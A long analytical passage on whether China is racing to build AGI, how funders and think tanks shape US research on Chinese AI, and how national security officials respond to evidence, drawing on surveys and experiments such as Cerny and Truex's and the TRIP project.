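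Companies have clearer ambitions than the state. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, expressed a commitment to building AGI at a closed meeting with investors in May 2026. Private remarks are better evidence than a press release, although founders have reason to sound ambitious to investors. Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Neither company speaks for the government, so to draw conclusions about Xi's aims, an analyst has to show that officials share the companies' goal or are paying for it.

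### Is China racing to AGI?

Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many sectors of the economy and aren't aiming for AGI. The national programmes focus on manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Chinese companies concentrate on cheaper models, wide adoption and robots, partly because they lack computing power. That June, on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Chan said China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously without making AGI the goal.

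*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as arguing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, that most of their influential advisers doubted it was imminent, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it.

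One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors traced the story's American promoters in an article for Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI.

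American companies could profit from talk of a Chinese race even if the race were real, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's case depends on the evidence about Chinese policy. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that it is plausible that a lead in AI could become permanent at some point.

Other analysts think the sceptics are looking for the wrong kind of project. American companies mostly expect to reach AGI through large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents state support for AI in robots, drones and vehicles, and finds that Chinese researchers see it as a path to AGI as well as a business. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by three of the same researchers, describes state-funded institutes exploring that approach. An earlier CSET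 study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, used scientists' public statements, their research and government announcements to show that China was also pursuing brain-inspired AI. If these analysts are right, the factory robots that Chan counts as evidence of adoption are also part of an AGI programme, and the small number of huge data centres in China is weaker evidence against such a programme than it seems.

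Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top priority in the Party's technology planning. Part of the evidence is Zhu's institute, which the Beijing city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. This is good evidence that the state is interested in AGI, but to show that it is a top priority, Johnson would need to compare AGI funding with that of other programmes. Scientists who want grants also have a reason to present work on robots as a step towards AGI.

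The strongest evidence that China seeks dominance in AI comes from the actions of its government, companies and individuals. Mahmood's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Mahmood also reports that the state has paid up to half the electricity costs of some large data centres and that DeepSeek researchers had to hand in their passports.

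Chinese companies' distillation of American models shows that they are determined to stay close to the best ones, but a company that only wanted a cheap and competitive product might do the same. The passport restrictions on DeepSeek's researchers are better evidence of what the state thinks, because officials rarely stop researchers from leaving the country over an ordinary commercial product. The restrictions show that someone in authority regards DeepSeek's knowledge as a strategic asset. That fits an AGI project, but it would also fit a strategy of widespread AI adoption, which depends on good models.

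The two camps are partly answering different questions. China's leaders could want to lead the world in AI by 2030 and expect to do so through robots and widespread use. Mahmood would then be right about dominance and Chan about AGI. David Edelman, a former White House adviser, said on the Brookings podcast that the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, but he also described the Chinese government and laboratories as pursuing applications.

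The claim that Chinese companies aren't pursuing AGI has become harder to defend. Thompson interviewed a dozen experts in September 2026 and found less certainty on this point than before. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and that other laboratories have told shareholders about AI that improves itself. Sheehan still thought that Xi saw AI as a tool for a huge number of industries, although it was by far the technology that China's leaders cared about most. On the public evidence, several leading companies are trying to build AGI, and the state supports them but hasn't organised its own programme around that goal.

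### What would distinguish the two readings

Analysts who believe China is making a serious state effort to build AGI and those who doubt it both look at whether the government is centralising compute. Transformer argues that such an effort would require centralisation, and that the government has made no concerted move towards it. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own one-fifth as much AI computing power as Google, spread among dozens of developers. Pooling it would be the main benefit of nationalising the industry. Mahmood sees early steps in that direction, such as a plan to link data centres in a national network.

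The key question is who gets the chips. If the government gave most of the best ones to one or two laboratories to train larger models, while manufacturers and hospitals didn't have enough, that would be strong evidence of a race to AGI. A network that mainly rented spare capacity to small businesses would fit Chan's account better.

A standard rule of probability shows how much each observation should count:

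odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if China is racing ÷ chance if it isn't)

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that China is racing to AGI. Subsidies for factory AI are likely either way, say 95% if China is racing and 98% if it isn't, so seeing them barely changes the odds. But suppose the chance of the government pooling its chips is 50% if China is racing and 5% if it isn't. Seeing the pooling would move the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of a race, while not seeing it would move them to about 2 to 1 against (50% ÷ 95%). If the government could hide the pooling half the time, not seeing it would move the odds to only about 4 to 3 against. These invented figures show why the absence of a visible state project should make an undecided analyst more sceptical of a race without settling the question.

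A larger supply of chips would also test whether shortages are what keep Chinese laboratories from training much bigger models. If so, the laboratories should start training them when chips become easier to get. If they use most of the new chips to serve customers instead, they probably kept their models smaller more by choice than because of shortages.

### Military-civil fusion

In 2015 Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy, under which civilian and military industry should serve each other. In 2017 he became head of a new Party commission to oversee it. Many American officials concluded that any technology sold to a Chinese company might reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

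There are sound reasons to treat every Chinese firm as a possible military supplier. A chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train a targeting system, and the seller can't easily check how a customer in China uses it. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a company would find it hard to refuse. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among about 66,000 People's Liberation Army procurement records from 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than traditional state-owned arms makers.

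Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), for the Center for a New American Security, that American officials often treated the strategy as already achieved when much of it was still an aspiration. A policy to bring private firms into defence work suggests that many had stayed out. Contract records don't show what share of private firms take part, because they cover only the firms that won contracts. Most of the PLA's AI suppliers could be private companies even if very few private AI companies work for it.

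The broad view is reasonable for some decisions but not others. An official licensing a powerful chip may refuse every Chinese buyer because a single diversion could do serious harm and would be hard to detect. The same assumption is a poor basis for estimating how much AI the PLA has, because the estimate would include AI that companies could supply but may not have. A policy based on it also gives Chinese companies no reason to turn down military work, since they would face the same restrictions either way.

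### How governments misread rivals

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis used diplomatic history and psychology to explain why governments misjudge each other. People tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, and to see a rival as more centralised and deliberate than it is. In research on China, someone who expects a race to AGI will interpret a robot factory as a disguised research programme, while a sceptic will interpret it as ordinary manufacturing. Mahmood describes distillation, theft and hacking as parts of a coordinated campaign, but rival companies facing the same shortage of chips might copy American models without coordination.

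An analyst can't determine from these biases which side is right. Jervis also stressed that which mistake is worse depends on the rival. Threatening a government that mainly wants security can provoke the hostility the threat was meant to prevent, while reassuring a government that wants to expand can encourage it to do so. Britain made the second mistake with Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, studied which evidence governments use to judge a rival's intentions. *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) covers how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how the Carter administration in the late 1970s and the Reagan administration in the 1980s viewed the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to check whether assessments of the rival's intentions changed when its weapons or behaviour changed, and whether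 officials gave those changes as their reasons. If military strength drove the assessments, for instance, officials should have become more alarmed as the rival's forces grew and cited that growth in their papers.

The intelligence agencies reasoned mostly from military forces, which they had spent years learning to count. Political leaders paid more attention to vivid information, especially personal meetings, and to evidence that fitted their existing theories. Neville Chamberlain badly misjudged Hitler when they met in September 1938, believing he could trust Hitler's word, while British intelligence was tracking German rearmament. Carter's advisers disagreed over what Soviet interventions in Africa meant, and Carter's own view hardened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Reagan grew to trust Mikhail Gorbachev through their summits and was largely right to, while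 American intelligence agencies remained wary because the Soviet arsenal was still large.

Yarhi-Milo's finding suggests that the same research will matter more to some officials than to others. But three cases can't establish a general law, and all of them concern Western governments judging a European military power. AI also has no equivalent of a missile count that analysts on all sides accept. In November 2026 Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs reports. China's short record of the meeting gave little further detail. If the pattern holds, that conversation will have shaped the president's view of China's intentions more than any count of Chinese chips, while intelligence analysts will have given more weight to the chips.

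## Who produces the research, who pays for it, and how it reaches officials

Foundations, companies and governments pay for most research on China's AI, and many of them have a stake in the policies it informs. The findings reach officials through hearings, private briefings, intelligence reports, newspapers and researchers who take government jobs. Scholars can count grants and footnotes, but they have a much harder time finding out what officials hear in private or whether a funder's money changes what researchers conclude.

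### Foundation money and CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, committed $55 million over five years to launch CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* also lists grants of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years in August 2021. The three commitments, made in under three years, total about $102 million.

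Open Philanthropy hoped that better advice would make national security officials more careful. It thought they were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. Helping the United States beat China was not its stated aim. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and lead governments to regulate it too early. CSET researchers later made some of the best-known arguments for restricting China's access to chips. Few people would have predicted this from Open Philanthropy's aims, though people who worry about advanced AI may have their own reasons for wanting to limit the supply of chips.

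The grant also paid for staff who knew the government well. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation, and its lead analyst, William Hannas, had been a senior China specialist at the CIA. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy itself. CSET also aimed to prepare people for policy jobs, and several of its staff later worked in the White House.

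Other think tanks received money from the same source. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants made by 2020 to CSIS, RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and WestExec, a consulting firm founded by former officials. An official who reads similar warnings from three of these organisations may take them for independent opinions, although Open Philanthropy may have helped all three take up the subject.

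The foundation acknowledged that such grants could do harm. It gave the example of a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, for an expected value of 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers the expected value to 20. Research on a rival's AI carries this kind of risk, since a report meant to make officials careful could persuade them to race instead.

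### Companies, contractors and government clients

Chip sellers benefit when officials believe that China will soon make its own chips. Jensen Huang made that prediction while running Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips in China.

Some American AI companies have the opposite interest. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips, so tighter controls would weaken its rivals with little harm to itself. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese firms hadn't distilled American models (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). His estimate of the current lead is close to CAISI's estimates from that spring and summer, so it needn't reflect Anthropic's interests. His estimate of the lead without distillation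 matters more for policy but is much harder to check, because it depends on what Chinese laboratories would have achieved otherwise, and much of the evidence is in American companies' account records.

Defence contractors sell weapons and software that governments are more likely to buy if a rival is advancing. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, counted at least $34.7 million from large defence contractors to 50 leading US think tanks over five years. The US government gave about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it to RAND, which does much of its research under government contract. These sums cover every subject the think tanks study, and some think tanks don't disclose their donors. Open Philanthropy's commitments to CSET alone were about three times the contractors' known total, so foundations' influence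 on AI research deserves at least as much scrutiny as that of arms makers.

When a government agency contracts out research, it chooses the questions and can often keep the answers secret. It may prefer to hear that the threat from China is growing if it wants a bigger budget, or that China is struggling if it has promised a quick success. An advantage of contract research is that the agency can give researchers secret data that outsiders never see.

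### Does the money change the conclusions?

Medicine has good evidence on how a study's funding relates to its conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that weren't, and found that the sponsored ones were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the product. The comparison was possible because many researchers had tested similar products and disclosed who paid. Reports on China's AI are fewer and address different questions, and there appears to be no comparable study of them.

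Some people who work in the field suspect that financial interests influence the research. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) quotes an interviewee who said that funders first want to know whether a think tank can influence policy, which favours people on good terms with policymakers. Several other interviewees thought that the military's budget needs encouraged people to exaggerate threats. Paul Triolo, who works on China at a consultancy, told The Wire China that Washington's groupthink also involved technology firms such as Palantir and Anduril, and called it "one huge self-licking ice cream cone". These are the impressions of well-placed people, and none shows that a researcher changed a finding to please a donor.

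A funder can also shape the debate by paying people who already agree with it. Researchers' conclusions would then match their funders' interests even if every researcher was sincere. To tell whether funders are choosing like-minded researchers or pressuring them, someone would have to follow the same researchers as they changed funders, or compare work that a funder accepted with similar proposals it turned down.

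### Pressure to sound hawkish

The political scientists Michael Cerny and Rory Truex studied a different kind of pressure, asking whether foreign policy professionals in Washington make themselves sound more hawkish on China (more in favour of confrontation) than they are. Between August and October 2023, they invited 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and similar organisations to take a survey. Only 495 completed it, a response rate of 6.3%. About 73% of respondents leaned Democratic and 11% Republican, and 27% had expertise on East Asia.

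The respondents disliked China's government but disagreed about what to do. Their average rating of China was 33 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the group that answered anonymously, 93% opposed declaring a new Cold War and 78% wanted to cooperate on shared concerns. But 34% thought that the United States had to contain China rapidly, while 43% disagreed. (Cerny and Truex weighted these figures to match the politics of the Washington area.)

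As an experiment within the survey, the researchers told a random half of the respondents that their answers were anonymous. They asked the other half to type their names and told them that researchers at Princeton University and the Carter Center, a non-profit organisation, would see their answers. If experts exaggerate because they fear looking soft on China, those who gave their names should have sounded more hawkish.

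Overall, named respondents were slightly more likely to call China an enemy, but the difference was within the margin of error. Cerny and Truex had predicted that junior staff would react most to being named, because they had careers to build. The experiment didn't support that prediction, and senior people gave somewhat more negative answers when named.

The experiment was a mild test of social pressure because respondents revealed their names to two academics, not to an employer or a congressional committee. Cerny and Truex also acknowledge that they are publicly associated with less confrontational views, so a respondent who wanted to please them would have given less confrontational answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about how freely experts speak in front of officials.

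### The 108 who reported pressure

At the end of the survey, 108 people, or 22%, said that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. In this group, the answers of named respondents did differ from those of unnamed ones. Named respondents were more likely to call China an enemy, see its military modernisation as a serious threat, support rapid containment and favour defending Taiwan. The differences were about a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a survey experiment.

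Cerny and Truex describe this result as exploratory. They estimated the effect of naming for 14 subgroups on three main measures, 42 estimates in all. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of those estimates would look significant by chance even if naming had no effect on anyone. The pressured group's answers moved in the same direction on several questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the questions aren't independent tests, because someone who supports containment will often support defending Taiwan too.

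The order of the questions is another problem. The researchers asked half of the respondents for their names before asking about pressure, which could have changed who reported it. If it did, the named and anonymous respondents who reported pressure were different kinds of people, and random assignment no longer makes them comparable.

More people also dropped out of the named group, which ended with 222 respondents, compared with 273 in the anonymous group. Suppose 50 people average 3.0 on a question about containment, and the ten most dovish, who average 2.0, leave when the researchers ask for their names. The remaining 40 average 3.25, although nobody has changed an answer. Cerny and Truex found that people friendlier to China did tend to drop out, but they argue that this made their estimates too small. That could be right if the people who left were the most likely to have adjusted their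 answers.

### Discourse mirroring

The researchers also interviewed 55 professionals between August 2023 and July 2024, most with expertise on East Asia. Few described outright censorship, although one said a boss had censored a piece for criticising current China policy too strongly. Most felt able to say what they thought, especially to close colleagues.

The more common habit was discourse mirroring, Cerny and Truex's term for presenting a view in the language of threat that the audience already uses. One interviewee described assuring officials of a shared commitment to national security before disagreeing about how to protect it. Others avoided the word "engagement", particularly with members of Congress. An analyst who favours talks with China on AI safety might begin with the danger of Chinese cyberattacks and present the talks as a way to reduce it.

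Someone who mirrors still makes the same recommendation, so mirroring is different from lying about one's views. But listeners may remember the threat better than the recommendation, and if everyone mirrors, each person will overestimate the others' hawkishness. One interviewee guessed that colleagues who were a five out of ten on hawkishness presented themselves as a seven. Cerny and Truex suspect that professionals do overestimate each other's hawkishness but say this is hard to prove.

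Of 75 written comments about pressure in the survey, 60 described pressure to be more hawkish, and a few described pressure to be less so. Two interviewees recalled that hawks had felt marginalised when Washington favoured free trade with China. People whose views fit current policy notice less pressure. In the least confrontational quarter of the sample, 34% reported it, compared with 16% in the most confrontational quarter.

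Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wire China that Washington had "a consensus of concern" about China but none on what to do, and cited long disputes over investment rules and TikTok. The survey answers support Sayers on that point. Cerny and Truex didn't ask about AI, so the answers aren't direct evidence about it. Their study is a reason to discount alarming language in a report on Chinese AI, but not a benchmark score or a chip count.

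### Testimony and private briefings

Public testimony is the easiest channel to follow. In October 2024 the think tank CSET published a report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with 115 research institutes that also invests in technology companies. The following February one of the report's co-writers, Hanna Dohmen, presented its findings to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 and which writes recommendations for Congress. Dohmen (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, also argued that export controls can only delay China's progress, so the United States must speed up its own innovation.

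Private briefings are harder to trace. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might happen to nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. Shortly before the study was published, Ash Carter, one of the researchers, presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus in the Senate within about three to four weeks. Their programme helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

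Open Philanthropy cites this case as an inspiration for its own grants. But by Carter's account, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. After the briefing, Carter stayed with three aides to draft the legislation. So the research probably improved the bill and may have led to it sooner, but the senators might have introduced one anyway. Historians know this much because the participants later wrote and spoke about a success. People have less reason to publicise a briefing that led to a bad decision or to none.

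### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

Some of the commission's work on AI in 2024 began with a 1 February hearing on emerging technologies, where Ngor Luong of CSET discussed Chinese investment in military AI and Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND discussed how China might use generative AI for online influence campaigns. In its annual report that November, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating.

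Those two subjects are far removed from a crash programme for AGI. Soon after the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the commission had offered no real evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The idea of such a programme was already circulating in Washington. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start its own AGI project.

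One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and he later became a senior State Department official. His advisory role doesn't show that Palantir had anything to do with the recommendation.

Congress didn't take up the commission's central proposal, at least in the first year. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 created no such programme. It did tell the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but that idea could have come from many other discussions of AGI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, a comparison the commission may have helped to make popular. But the mission uses AI to speed up scientific research, mainly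 through the Energy Department's laboratories, and doesn't aim to build AGI first.

### Which documents the government cites

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) measured citations on a much larger scale. It used a database of about two million American policy documents from 1998 to September 2021 to examine which ones government bodies cited. Its best-known result is that think tanks were the most cited source in 13 of 17 issue areas.

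That result covers only cited documents that themselves cite at least one scientific publication, which is 32,219 of 81,163, or about 40%. For the other 60%, government bodies mostly cited other government bodies. The result therefore shows that officials who cite science-based analysis often get it from think tanks, but not that think tanks are the government's main source of information in general.

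Kim and colleagues add that this accounts for "approximately 76%" of government citations. That figure may be the share of issue areas, since 13 is 76% of 17, or it may mean that those 13 areas contain 76% of the citations. It is very unlikely to be the think tanks' own share, because even in Congress, which relies on them more than other federal bodies do, they supply only about 58% of the science-based documents cited.

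The study also found that congressional committees prefer think tanks that share the majority's politics. When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher than under Republicans, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. This could be because committees often use research to support positions they already hold, because staff trust familiar organisations, or because each party works on different problems.

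The study has two large gaps for research on China's AI. Its data end a year before the chip controls of October 2022, and it doesn't separate documents on China or AI from everything else. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that citations also miss advice that reaches officials through private briefings, lobbying, the press, personal networks and people changing jobs. Neither Carter's meeting with the senators nor a classified assessment would have appeared in the data.

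### What officials say they read

Surveys can reveal some of this hidden use. In March 2023, Kurata and colleagues at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked 299 current and former national security officials about the intelligence they had received in government, and 86 replied. About 57% of those who answered the relevant question said the intelligence had influenced their policy decisions frequently or every time.

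The percentages imply that this was 47 people out of 82. If none of the officials who didn't answer would have agreed, the 47 would be only 16% of everyone invited. The think tank surveyed only people its staff already knew, and most of them had left government and were relying on memory. It is reasonable to conclude that many officials believe intelligence mattered to them, but the survey didn't cover whether they would have decided differently without it.

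The answers about everyday reading may be more reliable, because people have less reason to flatter themselves. For daily information, the officials relied more on news media (29% of their sources) than on the intelligence agencies (23%). More than half had to leave their desks to read classified material. A think tank's finding may therefore reach an official sooner through a newspaper article, usually one that omits the error margins, than through a formal briefing.

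The officials were also less satisfied with intelligence on technology. Only 10% named science and technology as the subject the agencies handled best, while 29% named it as one in clear need of improvement. Outside researchers can help here because they can test a published Chinese model without a security clearance.

### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment, created in 1973, is the Pentagon's internal think tank for long-term military competition. A net assessment compares both sides' strengths and weaknesses instead of describing only the rival. The office first studied the Soviet Union and later gave early warnings about China's military rise, according to a former staff member's defence of its record on the CNAS website (2025). It had only about a dozen staff and bought many studies from outside contractors.

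The New York Times (2025) put the cost of the Pentagon's long-range assessment office at $10–20 million a year. CSET, which does its research outside government, received a founding grant of about the same size from a private foundation, at $11 million a year. CSET publishes most of its work, whereas the political scientist Eliot Cohen recalled that some of the Pentagon office's products "went to only one or two consumers".

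On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to close the Office of Net Assessment, reassign its staff and cancel related contracts, as Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reported. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, reported that the Pentagon intended to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities. That October The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, and its new budget was smaller. It is hard to judge from the closure how much the office mattered, because that would require comparing the Pentagon's decisions with and without its advice. The gap lasted only about seven months, the office looks 20 to 30 years ahead, and most of the documents needed for the comparison are secret.

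## Whether officials change their minds when shown evidence

In surveys, most American foreign policy officials say they use social science research, and many say that agreement among experts would sway them. Experiments offer better evidence because they compare people who saw a finding with similar people who didn't. Brazilian mayors who heard about a cheap tax reform were more likely to adopt it, and national security officials who learned that their peers were overconfident gave more cautious answers. Neither experiment showed officials evidence about China's AI.

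### What officials say they use

The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary studies how scholars and officials use each other's work. The political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch reported on its first survey of officials, from 2011. Respondents were most likely to rate area studies (research on particular regions) as very useful and least likely to rate formal mathematical models that way. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* (2015) notes that the respondents were mostly senior Defense Department officials.

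The second survey, TRIP (2018), had a wider sample of 625 people who had worked on security, trade or development under Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush or Obama. About 54% said they related social science research to their work at least a few times a week. When asked how, 68% said research provided the intellectual background to their work, and 24% said it applied directly to specific parts of their work. This fits Weiss's view that conceptual use is the most common kind. The survey also found signs of tactical use, as 80% thought it at least somewhat important to seek out academic research as outside support for a policy.

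Officials preferred research on concrete problems. Sixty-four percent called policy analysis very useful, compared with 53% for contemporary case studies, 36% for quantitative analysis and 11% for experiments. More than half said lack of time was a very significant obstacle to using academic work, and 45% said the same of its abstractness. Judging by these answers, an official would probably rather read a short case study of one Chinese chipmaker than a statistical analysis of benchmark scores, even if the statistical analysis was better evidence.

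The *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) covers the third survey, which ran from November 2022 to January 2023. The researchers contacted 3,579 people, and 291 (about 8%) answered at least one question. When asked for up to three main sources of information on international affairs, 48% chose internet news and 20% chose academic articles or books. The list of answers didn't include classified reports, which 70% of officials in the previous survey had called very important.

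### Agreement among experts

In an experiment in the 2017 survey, TRIP told officials that 52%, 74% or 93% of international relations experts had concluded that a policy would benefit the United States, and asked whether this would make them more likely to support the policy. The percentage was chosen at random.

| Share of experts in favour | Officials answering | "More likely to support" |
|---|---|---|
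| 52% | 186 | 27% |
| 74% | 180 | 56% |
| 93% | 190 | 77% |

Each official saw a randomly assigned figure, so the 50-point difference between the top and bottom rows is good evidence that the figure affected their answers. But over a quarter said they would be more likely to support a policy on which experts were almost evenly divided, so some of them may have been inclined to say yes whatever the figure.

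The policy in the question also had no name, cost or opponents. A real official deciding on a chip control already has a view and has heard from companies that would lose sales. Agreement among experts on China's AI rarely comes close to 93%, so officials seldom face the situation in the bottom row.

### Why self-reports can overstate influence

Officials who value research are probably more willing to fill in a university questionnaire, and with a response rate of 8%, that alone could make research look much more popular than it is. The questions are also mostly about how often people use research, so an official who reads a journal every week but never changes a decision because of it counts as a frequent user.

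Good Authority suggests looking instead at what agencies ask for and pay for, such as the skills in job advertisements. It examined 75 projects the State Department had offered to undergraduate researchers. About 84% called for descriptive, historical or qualitative work and 12% for quantitative skills, which broadly agrees with what officials said in the first survey. The department may have kept the projects simple for the students, however. Even a perfect measure of demand would show what officials want to read but not whether it changes their decisions.

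### How sure officials are, and how often they are right

In the 2022 survey, 243 officials estimated the chance of war between the United States and China within ten years. About 28% put it below 20%, while 24% put it at 50% or higher. The estimates varied so widely that many must have been far off, yet 63% of the officials were at least somewhat confident in their answer.

It takes years to check a forecast like that, so researchers test officials' judgement on statements they can check sooner. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed answers from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were students at four defence colleges, which made the survey part of their courses, and in most classes over 90% took part. Each person estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as whether NATO's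 members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

The officials were badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each answer with the Brier score, a standard measure of error in which lower is better:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

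Each answer's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. If an official gives 90% to 100 statements, of which 57 are true, the average score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35. Answering 57% each time would have scored about 0.245. The officials in the study averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. They gave higher probabilities to statements that were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

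The study also tested whether evidence could change officials' judgements. Before the survey, a random group spent an average of two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence and looking at a chart of it. This group scored 0.274 and the rest scored 0.291. The difference is about two-fifths of the gap between 0.291 and 0.25, and it came almost entirely from giving less extreme answers. This suggests national security officials can respond to evidence about their own judgement, at least for the next half hour. Nobody tested them again later, so the effect may have worn off.

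### How the question changes the answer

Friedman also found that officials are too ready to believe any statement they are shown. For example, half of them might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%.

A bias of that size could matter near a decision threshold. Suppose a chip control is worth imposing only if the chance that the rival is within a year of parity is above 25%, and an official's considered estimate is 22%. If the bias adds five points to the probability the official gives any statement, an official asked "Is the rival that close?" answers 27% and favours the control. Asked "Is the rival further behind?", the same official with the same evidence answers 83%, which implies a 17% chance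 that the rival is close, and opposes the control.

In earlier experiments, published in 2017, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested how national security professionals respond to other people's estimates. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering more information, than those who read vaguer wording. That is a reason for analysts to give officials numbers, as long as the numbers accurately reflect the analysts' uncertainty.

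Survey answers are quick intuitions, and intelligence agencies have procedures for catching errors. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts, whose forecasts were, if anything, underconfident. But officials often decide under time pressure, and the colleges' students came from the ranks that go on to senior posts. The findings aren't direct evidence about Chinese officials, who don't attend these colleges.

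### The trial with Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with a national association of municipalities in Brazil. The work followed research through to a change in policy.

The first experiment tested whether evidence changes officials' beliefs. In it, 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then offer tickets for a prize draw in exchange for the results of a real study, and most received the results whatever they offered. On average they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's finding, although about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. Officials were no more receptive to findings that confirmed their views than to findings that contradicted them.

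The officials paid too little attention to how strong the evidence was. A study in Colombia had 1,420 participants and one in Jamaica had 130. The researchers calculated that an ideal reasoner would have given the Colombian result about 11 times as much weight, relative to prior beliefs, as the Jamaican one. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. Readers of research on China's AI face the same problem when one estimate comes from a few tests and another from dozens.

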